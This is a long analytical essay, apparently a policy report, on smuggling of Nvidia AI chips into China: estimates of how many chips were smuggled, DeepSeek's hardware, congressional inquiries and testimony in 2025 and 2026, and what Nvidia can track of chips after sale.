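The argument about support is better than the one about weight. The Standard's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite US curbs* reports Nvidia's response to the *Financial Times* investigation, which was that building data centres with smuggled products was inefficient both technically and financially because of the limits on its service and support. Large clusters break down, and a fault in one machine can interrupt work on many others. An authorised customer can get replacement parts under warranty and help from engineers who know the product, but the owner of a smuggled machine can't openly ask for either.

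Still, buyers of smuggled chips have other sources of help. Anyone can download Nvidia's standard drivers and CUDA, the software that lets programs use its chips. According to Digitimes, Chinese vendors advertised the smuggled B200s with testing and after-sales support, and typically sold them as ready-to-use machines with software already installed. In August 2025 the YouTube channel Gamers Nexus, which normally reviews computer hardware, released a film more than three hours long in which its presenter, Steve Burke, interviewed people in East Asia who trade in restricted Nvidia chips or repair them. The film is good evidence of how the trade works, but not of how large it is. People who can fix a card also may not know how to keep thousands of them running together.

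A smuggler may also get some of Nvidia's help before the chips leave for China. Grunewald and Fist retell a case from The Information in which a company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100s for $120 million. A broker in Malaysia helped it set up a shell company there, with a website and an email address, and rented data centre space where the chips could plausibly be kept if Nvidia's staff came to inspect. Some weeks later the chips went to China. The order was large enough to trigger a compulsory visit by Nvidia's staff to check that the equipment was properly installed, according to the reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). If the account is right, Nvidia's staff checked the installation before the buyer dismantled it.

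### Whether smuggled chips are a bad investment

Nvidia claims that smuggled data centres are inefficient compared with authorised ones, but a Chinese company can't legally build a data centre full of B200s. The relevant comparison for that company is between smuggled B200s and the chips it can buy legally.

In mid-2025, Grunewald and Fist estimated that the best banned chip had about seven times the AI training performance of the best chip Nvidia could legally send to China, and two to three times that of the best Chinese chip. They also counted 22 notable AI models developed entirely in China by 2025, of which only two were trained on Chinese chips. That is consistent with a strong preference for American hardware, but it isn't evidence of smuggling, since Chinese developers could legally buy H800s and H20s for part of that period.

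If a buyer paid the 50% markup reported for smuggled B200s and then lost a fifth of its computing time to faults, its hardware would cost nearly 90% more per hour of useful work than an American competitor's. That would be a terrible deal for anyone who could buy from Nvidia. But even with that loss, each chip would do between 1.6 and 2.4 times as much work as the best Chinese one, and a company short of power, space or time may gladly pay for that. The 20% loss is only an illustration. Nvidia would be right if the loss were much bigger, but the markup buyers were paying suggests they didn't expect that.

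Legal rental abroad is a better reason to doubt the economics of smuggling, because the data centre can get Nvidia's full support and the customer doesn't risk losing hardware to customs. Rental must reduce the demand for smuggled chips, but it can't eliminate it, because some companies will want the machines in their own buildings and there may not be enough to rent.

Even if large smuggled data centres were always a mistake, the fourth step wouldn't follow. A thousand buyers with two eight-chip servers each would have 16,000 chips in total, and none would need a cluster of thousands. Press reports summarised by Epoch AI suggest that much of the trade is like this. In July 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors online and spoke to 25, many of whom had dozens of chips to sell each month. A month later *The New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell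 the chips. One vendor said companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time.

### What the *Financial Times* found

The *Financial Times* based its $1 billion estimate on sales contracts, company filings and several people with direct knowledge of the deals, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs* (2025). This is stronger evidence than online advertisements because a contract specifies a product, a price and usually the parties.

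The reporters found that the B200 was widely available, though Nvidia had never been allowed to sell it in China. One seller, an Anhui company called Gate of the Era that was founded only in February 2025, reportedly sold close to $400 million worth of B200 machines from Super Micro. Swarajya notes that there was no evidence that Super Micro knew of or took part in the smuggling. The *Financial Times* said the same of Nvidia, according to PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion*.

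The $1 billion figure is also uncertain, because contracts can be forged or never carried out, and the same machine can appear in more than one sale. The figure is based on black-market prices, so it represents fewer chips than $1 billion would buy at Nvidia's normal prices. Epoch AI converts it to about 24,000 chips, assuming that a little over half were B200s.

Nvidia answers that smuggled data centres are inefficient, which does not deny that any of the transactions took place. At most, it means that the buyers spent their money badly. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, called chip smuggling to China "just a fact" and worried that what the bureau catches is "just the tip of the iceberg". Both remarks appear in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, a campaign page for a bill that Nvidia opposes.

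### Estimates of how many chips were smuggled

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips. Researchers have estimated the total by starting from the known cases and guessing how much else there was.

Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They made a separate estimate for each of two smuggling routes, using press reports for factors such as the number of sellers and how many chips each sells in a year. They then weighted the two results by how likely they thought each route was.

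The range is wide because the inputs also have wide ranges. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, largely followed the CNAS figures in its model for 2024, with 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. Multiplying the low values gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the high values gives 1.8 million. Both extremes are unlikely, but a few interviews with traders can't narrow the range much.

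Grunewald and Fist used their online search as a rough check. Listings that stated the seller's stock averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards. Applying those averages to all 132 listings gives about 100,000 chips. They call the data patchy and probably unreliable. Some advertisements may be fake, and several sellers may be advertising the same stock, but the biggest deals probably never appear on a public website.

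Their case is weaker on Singapore. They treat the 18% of Nvidia's revenue billed to Singapore as exports there, and infer that a reasonable share was really going to China. Billing addresses are little guide to where the chips went. Judging by their description of the model, the mistake doesn't feed directly into their estimate of 140,000 chips, but it makes the surrounding argument look stronger than it is. Their earlier forecast is also a reason for caution. In 2023 they gave a 50% chance that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024, less than a tenth of their later estimate for that year.

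Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate is the most detailed. The group made one calculation from chips leaving the legal supply chain and another from chips on sale in China, since a smuggled chip should normally appear in both. It combined the two, giving more weight to the first. It also compared its results with those of Grunewald and Fist, and with an estimate for 2025 by Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk. The figures below are chip counts, with 90% ranges in brackets.

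| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 140,000 (20,000 to 800,000) | Not covered |
| Zakaria, for ChinaTalk | Not covered | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) |

The three estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI based much of its resale calculation on the CNAS model. If the journalists' sources exaggerated in 2024, all three are probably too high.

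Epoch AI also measures smuggled computing power in "H100-equivalents", because a B200 can do more than twice the work of an H100. Its central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China, and the top of the range would be more than half. These figures exclude chips that Chinese customers rent abroad.

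Publicly alleged cases account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, about nine-tenths of them from the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases. Courts have not established either allegation, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between zero and 50,000 of the chips apparently missing from Megaspeed's data centres reached China. The Texas company that pleaded guilty exported only 1,776 H100s.

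The other big uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. If investigators have found 100,000 smuggled chips, the true total is 125,000 at a detection rate of 80%, but a million at 10%. Epoch AI considers that whole range and settles on a central value of 25%, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, though nobody knows whether the rate for chip smuggling is similar. Epoch AI also says it is "almost certain" that the total exceeds 300,000 H100-equivalents, which is too confident because its calculation from the supply side alone leaves a one-in-twenty chance that the total is below 180,000.

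Even the low estimates count against Nvidia's argument. Epoch AI's lower figures for the two years are 66,000 and 110,000 chips, and either would fill thousands of eight-chip servers. Anyone who concludes that large-scale smuggling hardly happens would have to reject most of the press investigations and the main allegation in the Super Micro case, and the size of a Grace Blackwell rack is no reason to reject them.

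Nvidia earlier responded to smuggling reports by saying that it insists its partners "strictly adhere to all export control restrictions" and that illicit trade "would be a burden on our business, not a benefit", as quoted by Grunewald and Fist. The second claim is plausible, because widespread smuggling could lead the government to restrict sales to more countries. But Nvidia is paid for the first sale wherever the chip ends up, so smuggling burdens it only if the government reacts. By December 2026, Huang had largely given up the claim that the hardware was easy to track, and repeatedly told senators that Nvidia cannot control how its chips move through the supply chain, according to NPR.

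## DeepSeek's chips and what Congress asked Nvidia

The congressional inquiries into Nvidia's customers grew out of the success of DeepSeek, an AI developer in Hangzhou that the hedge-fund manager Liang Wenfeng founded in 2023. In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a large language model. A month later it released R1, which it built on V3 and trained to work through problems step by step. R1 matched leading American models on several tests, and DeepSeek had said that training V3 cost only $5.6 million. Shares in American technology companies fell sharply.

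DeepSeek said it had trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could sell in China without a licence until October 2023. If DeepSeek had no better chips, the United States had let a Chinese competitor buy what it needed, and the remedy was a stricter rule. If it also had banned chips, someone had probably broken the law, and Nvidia's sales records might help identify who.

### What DeepSeek said it used

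According to DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the full training took 2.788 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. That is about 57 days of continuous running, and it comes to $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour. Meta had reported about 31 million chip-hours on the faster H100 for its largest Llama 3.1 model, so it was reasonable to wonder whether DeepSeek was leaving something out.

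The $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3 covers only one successful training run, as the company said. It excludes earlier experiments, salaries and the cost of buying the chips. DeepSeek could have owned many times more than the 2,048 chips it used for that run, so evidence of a large stock wouldn't show that it had lied about V3.

Owning H800s was not suspicious either, because US export thresholds allowed sales of the chip to China until October 2023. CSIS's *DeepSeek* reports that, according to former officials, people inside the government had understood the problem with the chip by December 2022. Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China over roughly the period between those dates, although that figure includes other products. The paper also points out that DeepSeek could hardly have admitted to using H100s, since that would have meant confessing to something illegal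 under US law. Its technical report's failure to mention H100s is therefore weak evidence that it had none.

Congress first addressed the chips Nvidia had sold to China legally. On 29 January 2025 John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, wrote to the national security adviser, Michael Waltz. They asked the administration to consider controlling the H20, and cited DeepSeek's H800s as an example of what happens when the government updates its rules too slowly (House Select Committee on China, 2025). They rejected the view that DeepSeek had proved export controls useless, noting that Liang had called the American embargo a major obstacle. They also wanted strict licensing for countries like Singapore unless those countries cracked down on shipments to China. They did not accuse Nvidia or DeepSeek of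 smuggling.

### H100s from third countries

That same month Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, said, without offering documents, that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. The analytics firm SemiAnalysis then estimated that DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia chips, a number that members of Congress later cited often.

According to Tech Policy Press' *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying*, the 60,000 chips are a mix of H100s, H20s, A100s and H800s. Chinese companies could once buy all of these except the H100s without a licence. SemiAnalysis estimated that about 10,000 were H100s, so most of the 60,000 could have been bought lawfully.

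Better evidence came in June 2025, when Reuters reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek had acquired H100s after the ban. 3DTested's account of the story, *Chinese AI firm DeepSeek reportedly using shell companies*, says these people put the number far below 50,000 and Reuters could not verify it. Nvidia's reply to Reuters was unusually specific: "Our review indicates that DeepSeek used lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100."

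Nvidia's reply addresses which chips DeepSeek used, but the sources were describing all the chips it had. DeepSeek could have trained V3 on H800s, as it said, and kept smuggled H100s for other work. Nvidia also didn't explain how it conducted its review. Its sales records would show few of the chips that a Chinese company bought through intermediaries, so a serious review would have needed information from DeepSeek or from people who worked with it.

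The link to Singapore is weaker. The Select Committee cited a Reuters report that Singapore had arrested three people who had allegedly sold advanced Nvidia chips to DeepSeek, according to FDD (2025), a policy brief from a Washington think tank. But the charges are for lying to suppliers about end users, and they don't establish that DeepSeek received any chips.

### Blackwell chips from dismantled data centres

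In December 2025 The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek was developing its next model on several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips. According to those sources, a buyer installs servers in a data centre in a country where the sale is allowed, waits for the supplier to inspect them, then takes them apart and ships them to China in pieces.

Nvidia said it had seen no evidence and received no tips that anyone had built "phantom" data centres to deceive it, then dismantled them and rebuilt them elsewhere. It called such smuggling far-fetched but said it pursues any tip it receives.

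The method was more plausible than Nvidia suggested. The company that moved 2,400 H100s out of Malaysia had reportedly done much the same, and prosecutors allege that the Super Micro defendants fooled inspectors with dummy servers. Neither case involves DeepSeek, so they don't show that DeepSeek benefited from the method.

In February 2026, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, which were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had got the chips. The official may have seen intelligence that journalists can't, but nobody outside the government could check the claim. It came while policymakers in Washington were arguing about whether to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China.

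Nvidia has lawfully sold some weaker Blackwell chips in China, such as gaming cards. But its top data-centre models, such as the B200, have always needed a licence, and Nvidia had reported none. If the official meant those models and was right about their location, there was almost certainly a violation. It would be less serious to claim only that DeepSeek trained on Blackwells, because DeepSeek might have rented them legally in another country.

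### Engineering help from Nvidia

The complaint about Nvidia's engineering help doesn't depend on any chips having been smuggled. Moolenaar made it in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 28 January 2026, which the House Select Committee on China (2026) published. Citing records that Nvidia had given his committee, he wrote that its technology staff had provided "extensive technical support" and helped DeepSeek train much more efficiently. He said this help let DeepSeek nearly match the performance of the best American models using what he called "deprecated" H800s, and that this weakened the export controls.

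Moolenaar mainly quotes two passages from the records, one that mentions "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware" and one that gives a figure of 2.788 million H800 hours. Reporters picked up the first, as in Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026). But DeepSeek's technical report of December 2024 contains the same sentence about H800 hours and the same co-design phrase, which it uses to describe DeepSeek's own work. A Nvidia employee summarising that public paper for colleagues could have written both passages.

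Those two quotations don't show how much of the improvement came from Nvidia, though the committee may have better evidence in the documents. The other passages Moolenaar quotes are better evidence of a working relationship. Nvidia described its purpose as promoting the AI "ecosystem flywheel" and improving its own products. It also proposed offering DeepSeek's model as a NIM, a ready-made package that business customers can run on Nvidia hardware, and described using R1 to write some of the low-level code that runs on its chips. Nvidia had an obvious commercial reason to do this, since a popular model that runs well on its chips helps sell them.

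Moolenaar did not allege that Nvidia's help to DeepSeek was illegal. US rules can require a licence for technical information as well as for hardware, but he didn't say that Nvidia had shared any information that needed one. He wrote that DeepSeek had appeared to be a civilian laboratory, was on no US blacklist, and was not identified in the public record as a military contractor. The October 2023 rule had required a licence for new H800s for over a year when V3 came out, but it did not stop Chinese companies from using the ones they already owned.

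The Commerce Department had just issued a rule requiring exporters of H200 chips to China to certify that the chips will not serve military users. Moolenaar argued that such a certification would be worth little, because Nvidia had worked with DeepSeek and still failed to see its military uses. He wanted strict enforcement even if it effectively ended H200 exports to China.

This is a good argument about how little a supplier can promise, but the example is not ideal. Moolenaar cited procurement records and reports that Chinese military hospitals and planning units were using DeepSeek's models. Anyone can download those models for free, so a military hospital can use one even if DeepSeek never worked for the army and the hospital has no Nvidia chips. A certificate about who uses an H200 would not control who later uses a model trained on it.

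Nvidia replied publicly that it would be nonsensical for China's military to depend on American technology, and that critics of the administration were unintentionally helping foreign competitors. 3DTested's *Nvidia says Chinese military dependence on American tech would be nonsensical* notes that the reply did not address the letter's claims about DeepSeek. Nvidia could have said that helping a lawful customer was normal, or that Moolenaar had exaggerated its role, but it responded instead about the Chinese military's hardware.

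### The Select Committee's demands of April 2025

By April 2025 Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi had turned from legally sold chips to possible smuggling. On 16 April their committee, the House Select Committee on China, released a report, *DeepSeek Unmasked*, and sent Nvidia a letter. The committee wrote in its announcement, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), that DeepSeek had "reportedly" used over 60,000 Nvidia chips, which "may have been" obtained by circumventing export controls. Under the heading "Corporate Complicity", it accused Huang of having Nvidia design a modified chip to exploit loopholes after the October 2023 rule.

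The modified chip was evidently the H20, which the government had put under a licence requirement a week before the report came out. A company that designs a product to fall just under a legal limit is following the limit, whatever its motives. This part of the report has no bearing on whether anyone smuggled chips.

In the letter to Huang, the two representatives wrote that DeepSeek's success suggested "loopholes or indirect channels may still exist", as quoted in Stocktwits' *Nvidia Faces House Panel Probe Over Alleged Supply To China's DeepSeek*. They asked for three sets of records by 30 April:

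- A list of every customer in China or the ASEAN countries of Southeast Asia that had acquired more than 499 AI chips since the start of 2020. Shilov, in *Lawmakers demand answers from Nvidia over suspected GPU diversions to China*, reports that Nvidia was to name the buyer and the end user and give the types, quantities, dates and stated final destination.
- All communications between Nvidia and DeepSeek or related companies.
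- Contracts with Chinese organisations that were under US trade or security restrictions.

With the customer list, investigators could have checked whether the chips in each large order were at their stated destination. But Nvidia would have had trouble compiling the list, since it only estimates who its indirect customers are. The list could also have missed smugglers who stayed below the 500-chip threshold. Traders in China have described orders of 200 or 300 chips, and a smuggler could have used several shell companies to keep each company's purchases under 500.

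Nvidia responded publicly the same day. It said that it follows "the government's directions to the letter" and that products billed to Singapore go elsewhere, "including the United States and Taiwan, not to China", according to Bloomberg's report in Claims Journal (2025). That was a fair reply to anyone who had misread the Singapore revenue, but it didn't address diversion, which usually happens after the first delivery.

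The House Select Committee on China soon dropped its qualifications. *The Select* (2025), the committee's newsletter of 25 April, described the report as revealing that Nvidia chips "were illicitly diverted" to DeepSeek through shell companies and other vendors. The wording nine days earlier had been "may have been", and the newsletter does not explain the change. A later report by the committee again said that its investigation had revealed training on "restricted Nvidia chips". The word "restricted" is ambiguous here, because the H800 and H20 both became restricted after Chinese companies had lawfully bought large numbers of them.

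*Letter to Committee Chairs Convene Nvidia Chip Diversion Hearing* asked for a public hearing after prosecutors brought a case that matches the Florida charges of November 2025. It argued that the defendants had set up a company right after the 2022 controls and bought Nvidia products through it, which should have raised several of BIS's red flags. That is reasonable, although whoever sold to the company would have seen those flags first, and the seller may not have been Nvidia. Congress did not hold a hearing with Huang until a year later.

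### The letters of 2026

Moolenaar addressed his January 2026 letter to the Commerce Department and requested nothing from Nvidia. He asked the department to clarify the military-use restrictions in the H200 rule, propose limits on Chinese AI models in the United States, and brief him by 13 February. Switching from Nvidia to the department made some sense, because Nvidia had already supplied documents about DeepSeek and only the department could change the rule.

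Warren's letter of 1 June 2026 went to Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, and to Brooke Seawell, who chairs the audit committee of its board. An audit committee oversees a company's accounts and often its legal compliance, so Warren was asking whether anyone above Nvidia's managers had checked their work. The Senate Banking Committee published the letter, in which she put four questions, with answers due by 18 June:

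1. Did the audit committee agree that diversion worth billions of dollars was a material legal or regulatory risk to Nvidia?
2. Had it evaluated Nvidia's export compliance, customer checks and monitoring of products after sale since the Super Micro indictment?
3. Had it commissioned any independent evaluation of the compliance programme, for example from outside auditors?
4. What records had it received to support executives' claims that there was "no evidence" of diversion?

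The last question was the most useful because an honest answer would show whether Nvidia had investigated before Huang made his public assurances. Any such investigation should have produced records that Nvidia could send.

Warren's other evidence was mixed. She noted that Nvidia still listed Super Micro as a partner after prosecutors had charged a Super Micro co-founder, and she cited press reports that US officials suspected a Thai company, OBON, of diverting Nvidia chips to the Chinese technology group Alibaba. She also cited Culper Research, which alleged that China drove more than 20% of Nvidia's revenue from computing products in fiscal 2026. Culper is a short seller, so it profits if Nvidia's share price falls. Its figure also combines illegal diversion with sales to Southeast Asian intermediaries, some of which may lawfully rent computing time to Chinese customers.

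### What Nvidia handed over

Nvidia answered part of what Congress had asked for. There is no public sign that it answered everything.

| Request to Nvidia | Due | Known response |
|---|---|---|
| Large customers in China and Southeast Asia, with end users | 30 April 2025 | A public statement; no sign of a list |
| Communications with DeepSeek | 30 April 2025 | Nvidia gave the committee records on DeepSeek by January 2026 |
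| Contracts with restricted Chinese organisations | 30 April 2025 | No public sign of any |
| Warren's four questions | 18 June 2026 | No public reply |

Companies often answer such letters privately, and Nvidia may have done so. But an exchange from December 2026 suggests that the committee was still unhappy with what it knew about Nvidia's customers. Moolenaar asked Teter whether he was surprised that the media knew more about those customers than the company did, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026). He probably would not have asked this if Nvidia had supplied a complete list of end users.

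Nvidia was free to ignore most of these requests, because only a subpoena, not a letter from a member of Congress, creates a legal duty to comply. The Select Committee could issue subpoenas, and it subpoenaed three Chinese telecoms companies in the same month it wrote to Nvidia. Warren could not issue one herself because she was the senior minority member of her committee, and a committee subpoena needs the chairman or a majority.

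Warren could also seek the government's own files, because the Export Control Reform Act requires the government to give export-control information to the responsible committee's chairman or senior minority member on request. The title of the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (23 July 2026) describes her as using a statutory power to demand information about the administration's failure to enforce the controls. This kind of power covers what Nvidia had told the government, but not the minutes of Nvidia's audit committee.

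### The inquiries of November and December 2026

The requests led to sworn testimony after *The New York Times* reported in late October 2026 that US officials suspected a former Megaspeed executive close to Huang of working for Chinese intelligence. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reports that Beijing called the allegation baseless and Huang said he did not believe it. The allegation mattered to the export inquiry because investigators already suspected Megaspeed of diverting chips.

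Members of Congress first told the Commerce Department, the State Department and the White House to preserve all records on exports of Nvidia's advanced chips to China, or to companies that might divert them there. Their letter of 11 November, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published, asked for written confirmation by 17 November. A day later the senior Democrats on two tax committees sent Lutnick their own request as part of an investigation into how the administration had approved H200 sales, according to the Senate Finance Committee (2026). Under the arrangement for those sales, the chips travel from Taiwan to the United States for a security review, the government collects a 25% tariff on them, and Nvidia then exports them to China under licence. The Democrats called this an unconstitutional tax on exports.

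Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had more power than the people who wrote those letters. He asked Huang to appear on 3 December and Lutnick on 10 December, and warned that the committee would use "all tools at our disposal, including subpoenas", according to Pringle (2026), in *Senate Banking Committee asks Jensen Huang and Howard Lutnick to testify*. Huang had just resigned as chief executive, and Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later.

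The House questioned Huang first, in a transcribed interview with the Select Committee and the Foreign Affairs Committee on 1 December. Such interviews often take place without an oath, but the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) shows that Huang was under oath. A deliberate lie about something important could therefore be perjury. The transcript ran to 253 pages, according to NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026).

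Teter followed on 2 December, also under oath. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had identified Teter as the executive with whom "the buck stops" on export compliance, according to *Nvidia’s Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness* (Stanciuc, 2026). The same article reports that the Justice Department had subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness. The subpoena means prosecutors thought the company had evidence they needed, and it is not an accusation. Unlike Warren's letter, it placed Nvidia under a legal duty.

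The committees' leaders were inconsistent in how they described Teter's interview. That evening, Moolenaar said that Teter could not give "straight answers" about export compliance (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2026). Five days later, he and Mast released the transcript and said they had appreciated Teter's candour, but they still saw "real questions" about whether Nvidia had maintained basic compliance systems. They also said that in one passage Teter did not accept responsibility for the damage to Nvidia's credibility.

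Apart from Megaspeed, Teter's most important evidence concerned the H200 rule that Moolenaar had discussed in January. *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026), by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority, says that around early 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, sent Teter proposed national security conditions for H200 sales to China. It says Teter shared them with Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu, combined their edits into a single position, and then, at Kessler's request, joined a call with several US agencies to explain what the Chinese companies wanted.

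The head of BIS had apparently asked for this help, and governments often ask companies whether a draft rule is workable, so it would be unfair to say Nvidia acted behind the government's back. But the conditions were meant partly to keep the chips away from China's military, and the companies editing them were the ones that would have to follow them. According to the same summary, Teter also questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered. It does under the H200 rule, which restricts which users in China may have the chips or use them remotely.

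Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, gave a broader account at the next day's hearing. He said Teter had testified to having direct access to shape export-control rules before the department issued them (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026, *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*). The majority's summary supports this for the H200 conditions but doesn't mention other rules.

At that hearing, on 3 December, Huang testified in public and under oath. Scott opened by announcing that he would demand that Nvidia preserve all documents and correspondence on the subject, "no matter how tangential", according to Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. A demand like this mainly puts the company on notice. It is not a court order, and it doesn't require Nvidia to hand anything over. Destroying records to obstruct a congressional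 inquiry is a crime, and a written warning makes it harder for an executive to claim that the destruction was accidental.

Some senators wanted to question Nvidia's directors as well. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, called for subpoenas to board members, and Scott and Warren signalled they were open to subpoenaing the entire board. Warren had asked in June whether the audit committee had ever examined the claim that there was no evidence of diversion, a question the directors could answer.

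The only subpoena the committee authorised that day was for Lutnick. He had agreed on 2 December to testify on the 17th, after repeated negotiations and White House involvement. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, nevertheless proposed a subpoena in case Lutnick backed out. The committee approved it by voice vote with no audible opposition, so Scott can issue it without asking members again.

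Enforcing a subpoena against Lutnick would be harder. The Senate can ask a federal court to order a private person, such as an Nvidia director, to obey a subpoena, but the law that allows this generally excludes executive branch officials acting in their official capacity. Senators could instead vote to hold Lutnick in contempt, but the Justice Department, which is part of the same administration, would have to prosecute him. Some members of Congress had suggested pressuring him by withholding money from his department or taking away his authority over export controls, according to *Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony* (Mollman, 2026). A White House official said that Trump had complete confidence in him.

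In June, Warren could only ask Nvidia's audit committee to answer her. Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, and she is in line to chair the Senate committee that can compel the audit committee to respond.

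## What Nvidia can see of a chip after it is sold

The day before Huang's Senate hearing, Teter told the two House committees that Nvidia does not know the location of every export-controlled chip it ships abroad. He said this was because the chips have no inherent tracking mechanism and Nvidia sells them through several channels, according to a Reuters report on the transcript (AsiaOne, *Takeaways from Nvidia lawyer's testimony on China chip sales*, 2026).

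For both reasons, Nvidia has no complete list, but it can notice diversion with much less information. For example, a supplier that knows a customer should have 2,000 chips in Johor can learn a lot by asking to see them.

### What "cannot monitor" could mean

A company that says it can't monitor its products after sale might mean any of these things:

- The hardware sends nothing back to the manufacturer.
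- The manufacturer has no contract with whoever owns the product now.
- The manufacturer knows the owner but has no right to inspect the product or collect data from it.
- The manufacturer could monitor the product, or demand the right to, but has chosen not to.

Nvidia's statements are mostly about the hardware. In December 2025 Nvidia wrote that its GPUs "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors" in an announcement of software that would send data from customers' GPUs to an Nvidia cloud service. The software does not contradict that statement, because the owner has to install it. In an earlier blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia also rejected controls built into chips but supported monitoring software "with the user's knowledge and consent".

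The claim about hardware is probably right, but narrower than it sounds. Nvidia's recent chips carry certificates that let them sign messages, which Nvidia can use to verify that a chip is genuine. A chip can therefore identify itself, but only if software on the server requests this and sends the response over a network.

Teter's point about sales channels concerns contracts. It explains well why Nvidia loses track of a card that a distributor resells for cash, but much less well why it would lose track of thousands of chips bought by a cloud company that works with Nvidia's engineers and wants the next model as soon as it comes out.

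Nvidia has some control over whether it has a right to inspect chips after selling them, because the seller of a scarce product can make inspection a condition of sale. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The requirement needed no new hardware, so the lack of such monitoring before then was at least partly a choice.

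Nvidia has not described the lack of compulsory monitoring as a choice, but it had reasons to choose it. A cloud company may not want its supplier to watch how busy its machines are. Some people already suspected that Nvidia's chips contained secret controls, and compulsory monitoring would not have reassured them.

### What Nvidia learns without tracking

Nvidia had several other ways of learning about a chip after sale before it released Fleet Intelligence.

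| Source | What it can reveal | What it misses | Known use by Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders and partner reports | Who bought from the server maker, and how much | Later resale, and buyers who lie about the end user | Nvidia uses them to estimate sales to indirect customers |
| Serial numbers | Which original sale a particular chip came from | Any chip whose number nobody reads and reports | Its software collects them; no known case of tracing a smuggled chip |
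| Warranty and repair requests | A chip with an unexpected owner or in an unexpected country | Chips that independent shops repair | Nvidia says it refuses service to diverted products; no known case of finding one this way |
| Software licences and updates | A licensee's name, or the network address of a download | Free drivers, and copies that people pass on | None known |
| Support calls and engineering work | What a customer runs, and on which chips | Customers who lie or never call | Close contact with DeepSeek; no known use to detect diversion |
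| Site visits | Whether the machines are there that day | What happens after the visit | Visits in Malaysia |
| Tips | A particular shipment or seller | Smuggling that nobody reports | Nvidia says it pursues every tip |

Nvidia learns more from orders than its description of a long supply chain might suggest. Teter testified that the company usually knows who buys from server makers such as Dell and Super Micro. According to AsiaOne, he added that Nvidia may not know those buyers' own customers, and that the customers of cloud companies are much harder to see.

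If Dell sells 100 servers to a distributor in Kuala Lumpur, Nvidia will probably learn the distributor's name but may not learn which data centre gets the servers. A shell company set up to deceive Dell will also deceive Nvidia unless someone looks into the name on the order.

If customs officers find a server in Shenzhen and send Nvidia the serial numbers, the company should be able to tell them which direct customer bought the chips. The officers would then have to trace the resales from that customer. Identifying the buyer could help a prosecution a great deal, but Nvidia can't do it this way until someone has found the server.

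Nvidia refuses to support diverted products, so a company with smuggled chips has no reason to call for help, and Nvidia loses a chance to find out about the chips. A lack of suspicious repair requests is therefore very weak evidence that few chips have been smuggled. The policy may still be worth having because it makes smuggled chips less useful.

Nvidia learns even less from free software. A download of its standard drivers from a Chinese IP address could be for a gaming card or a lawfully purchased H20, and one engineer can copy the file to a thousand machines. Nvidia learns more from paid software because each licence comes with a customer's name, though a smuggler can avoid buying a licence.

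Nvidia can learn a lot about a customer through support and engineering work. It assured Reuters that DeepSeek had used H800s, not H100s, and that assurance would have had little credibility without such information. Nvidia can't reasonably give assurances about which chips a Chinese customer used to run its models and also maintain that it has no way of knowing.

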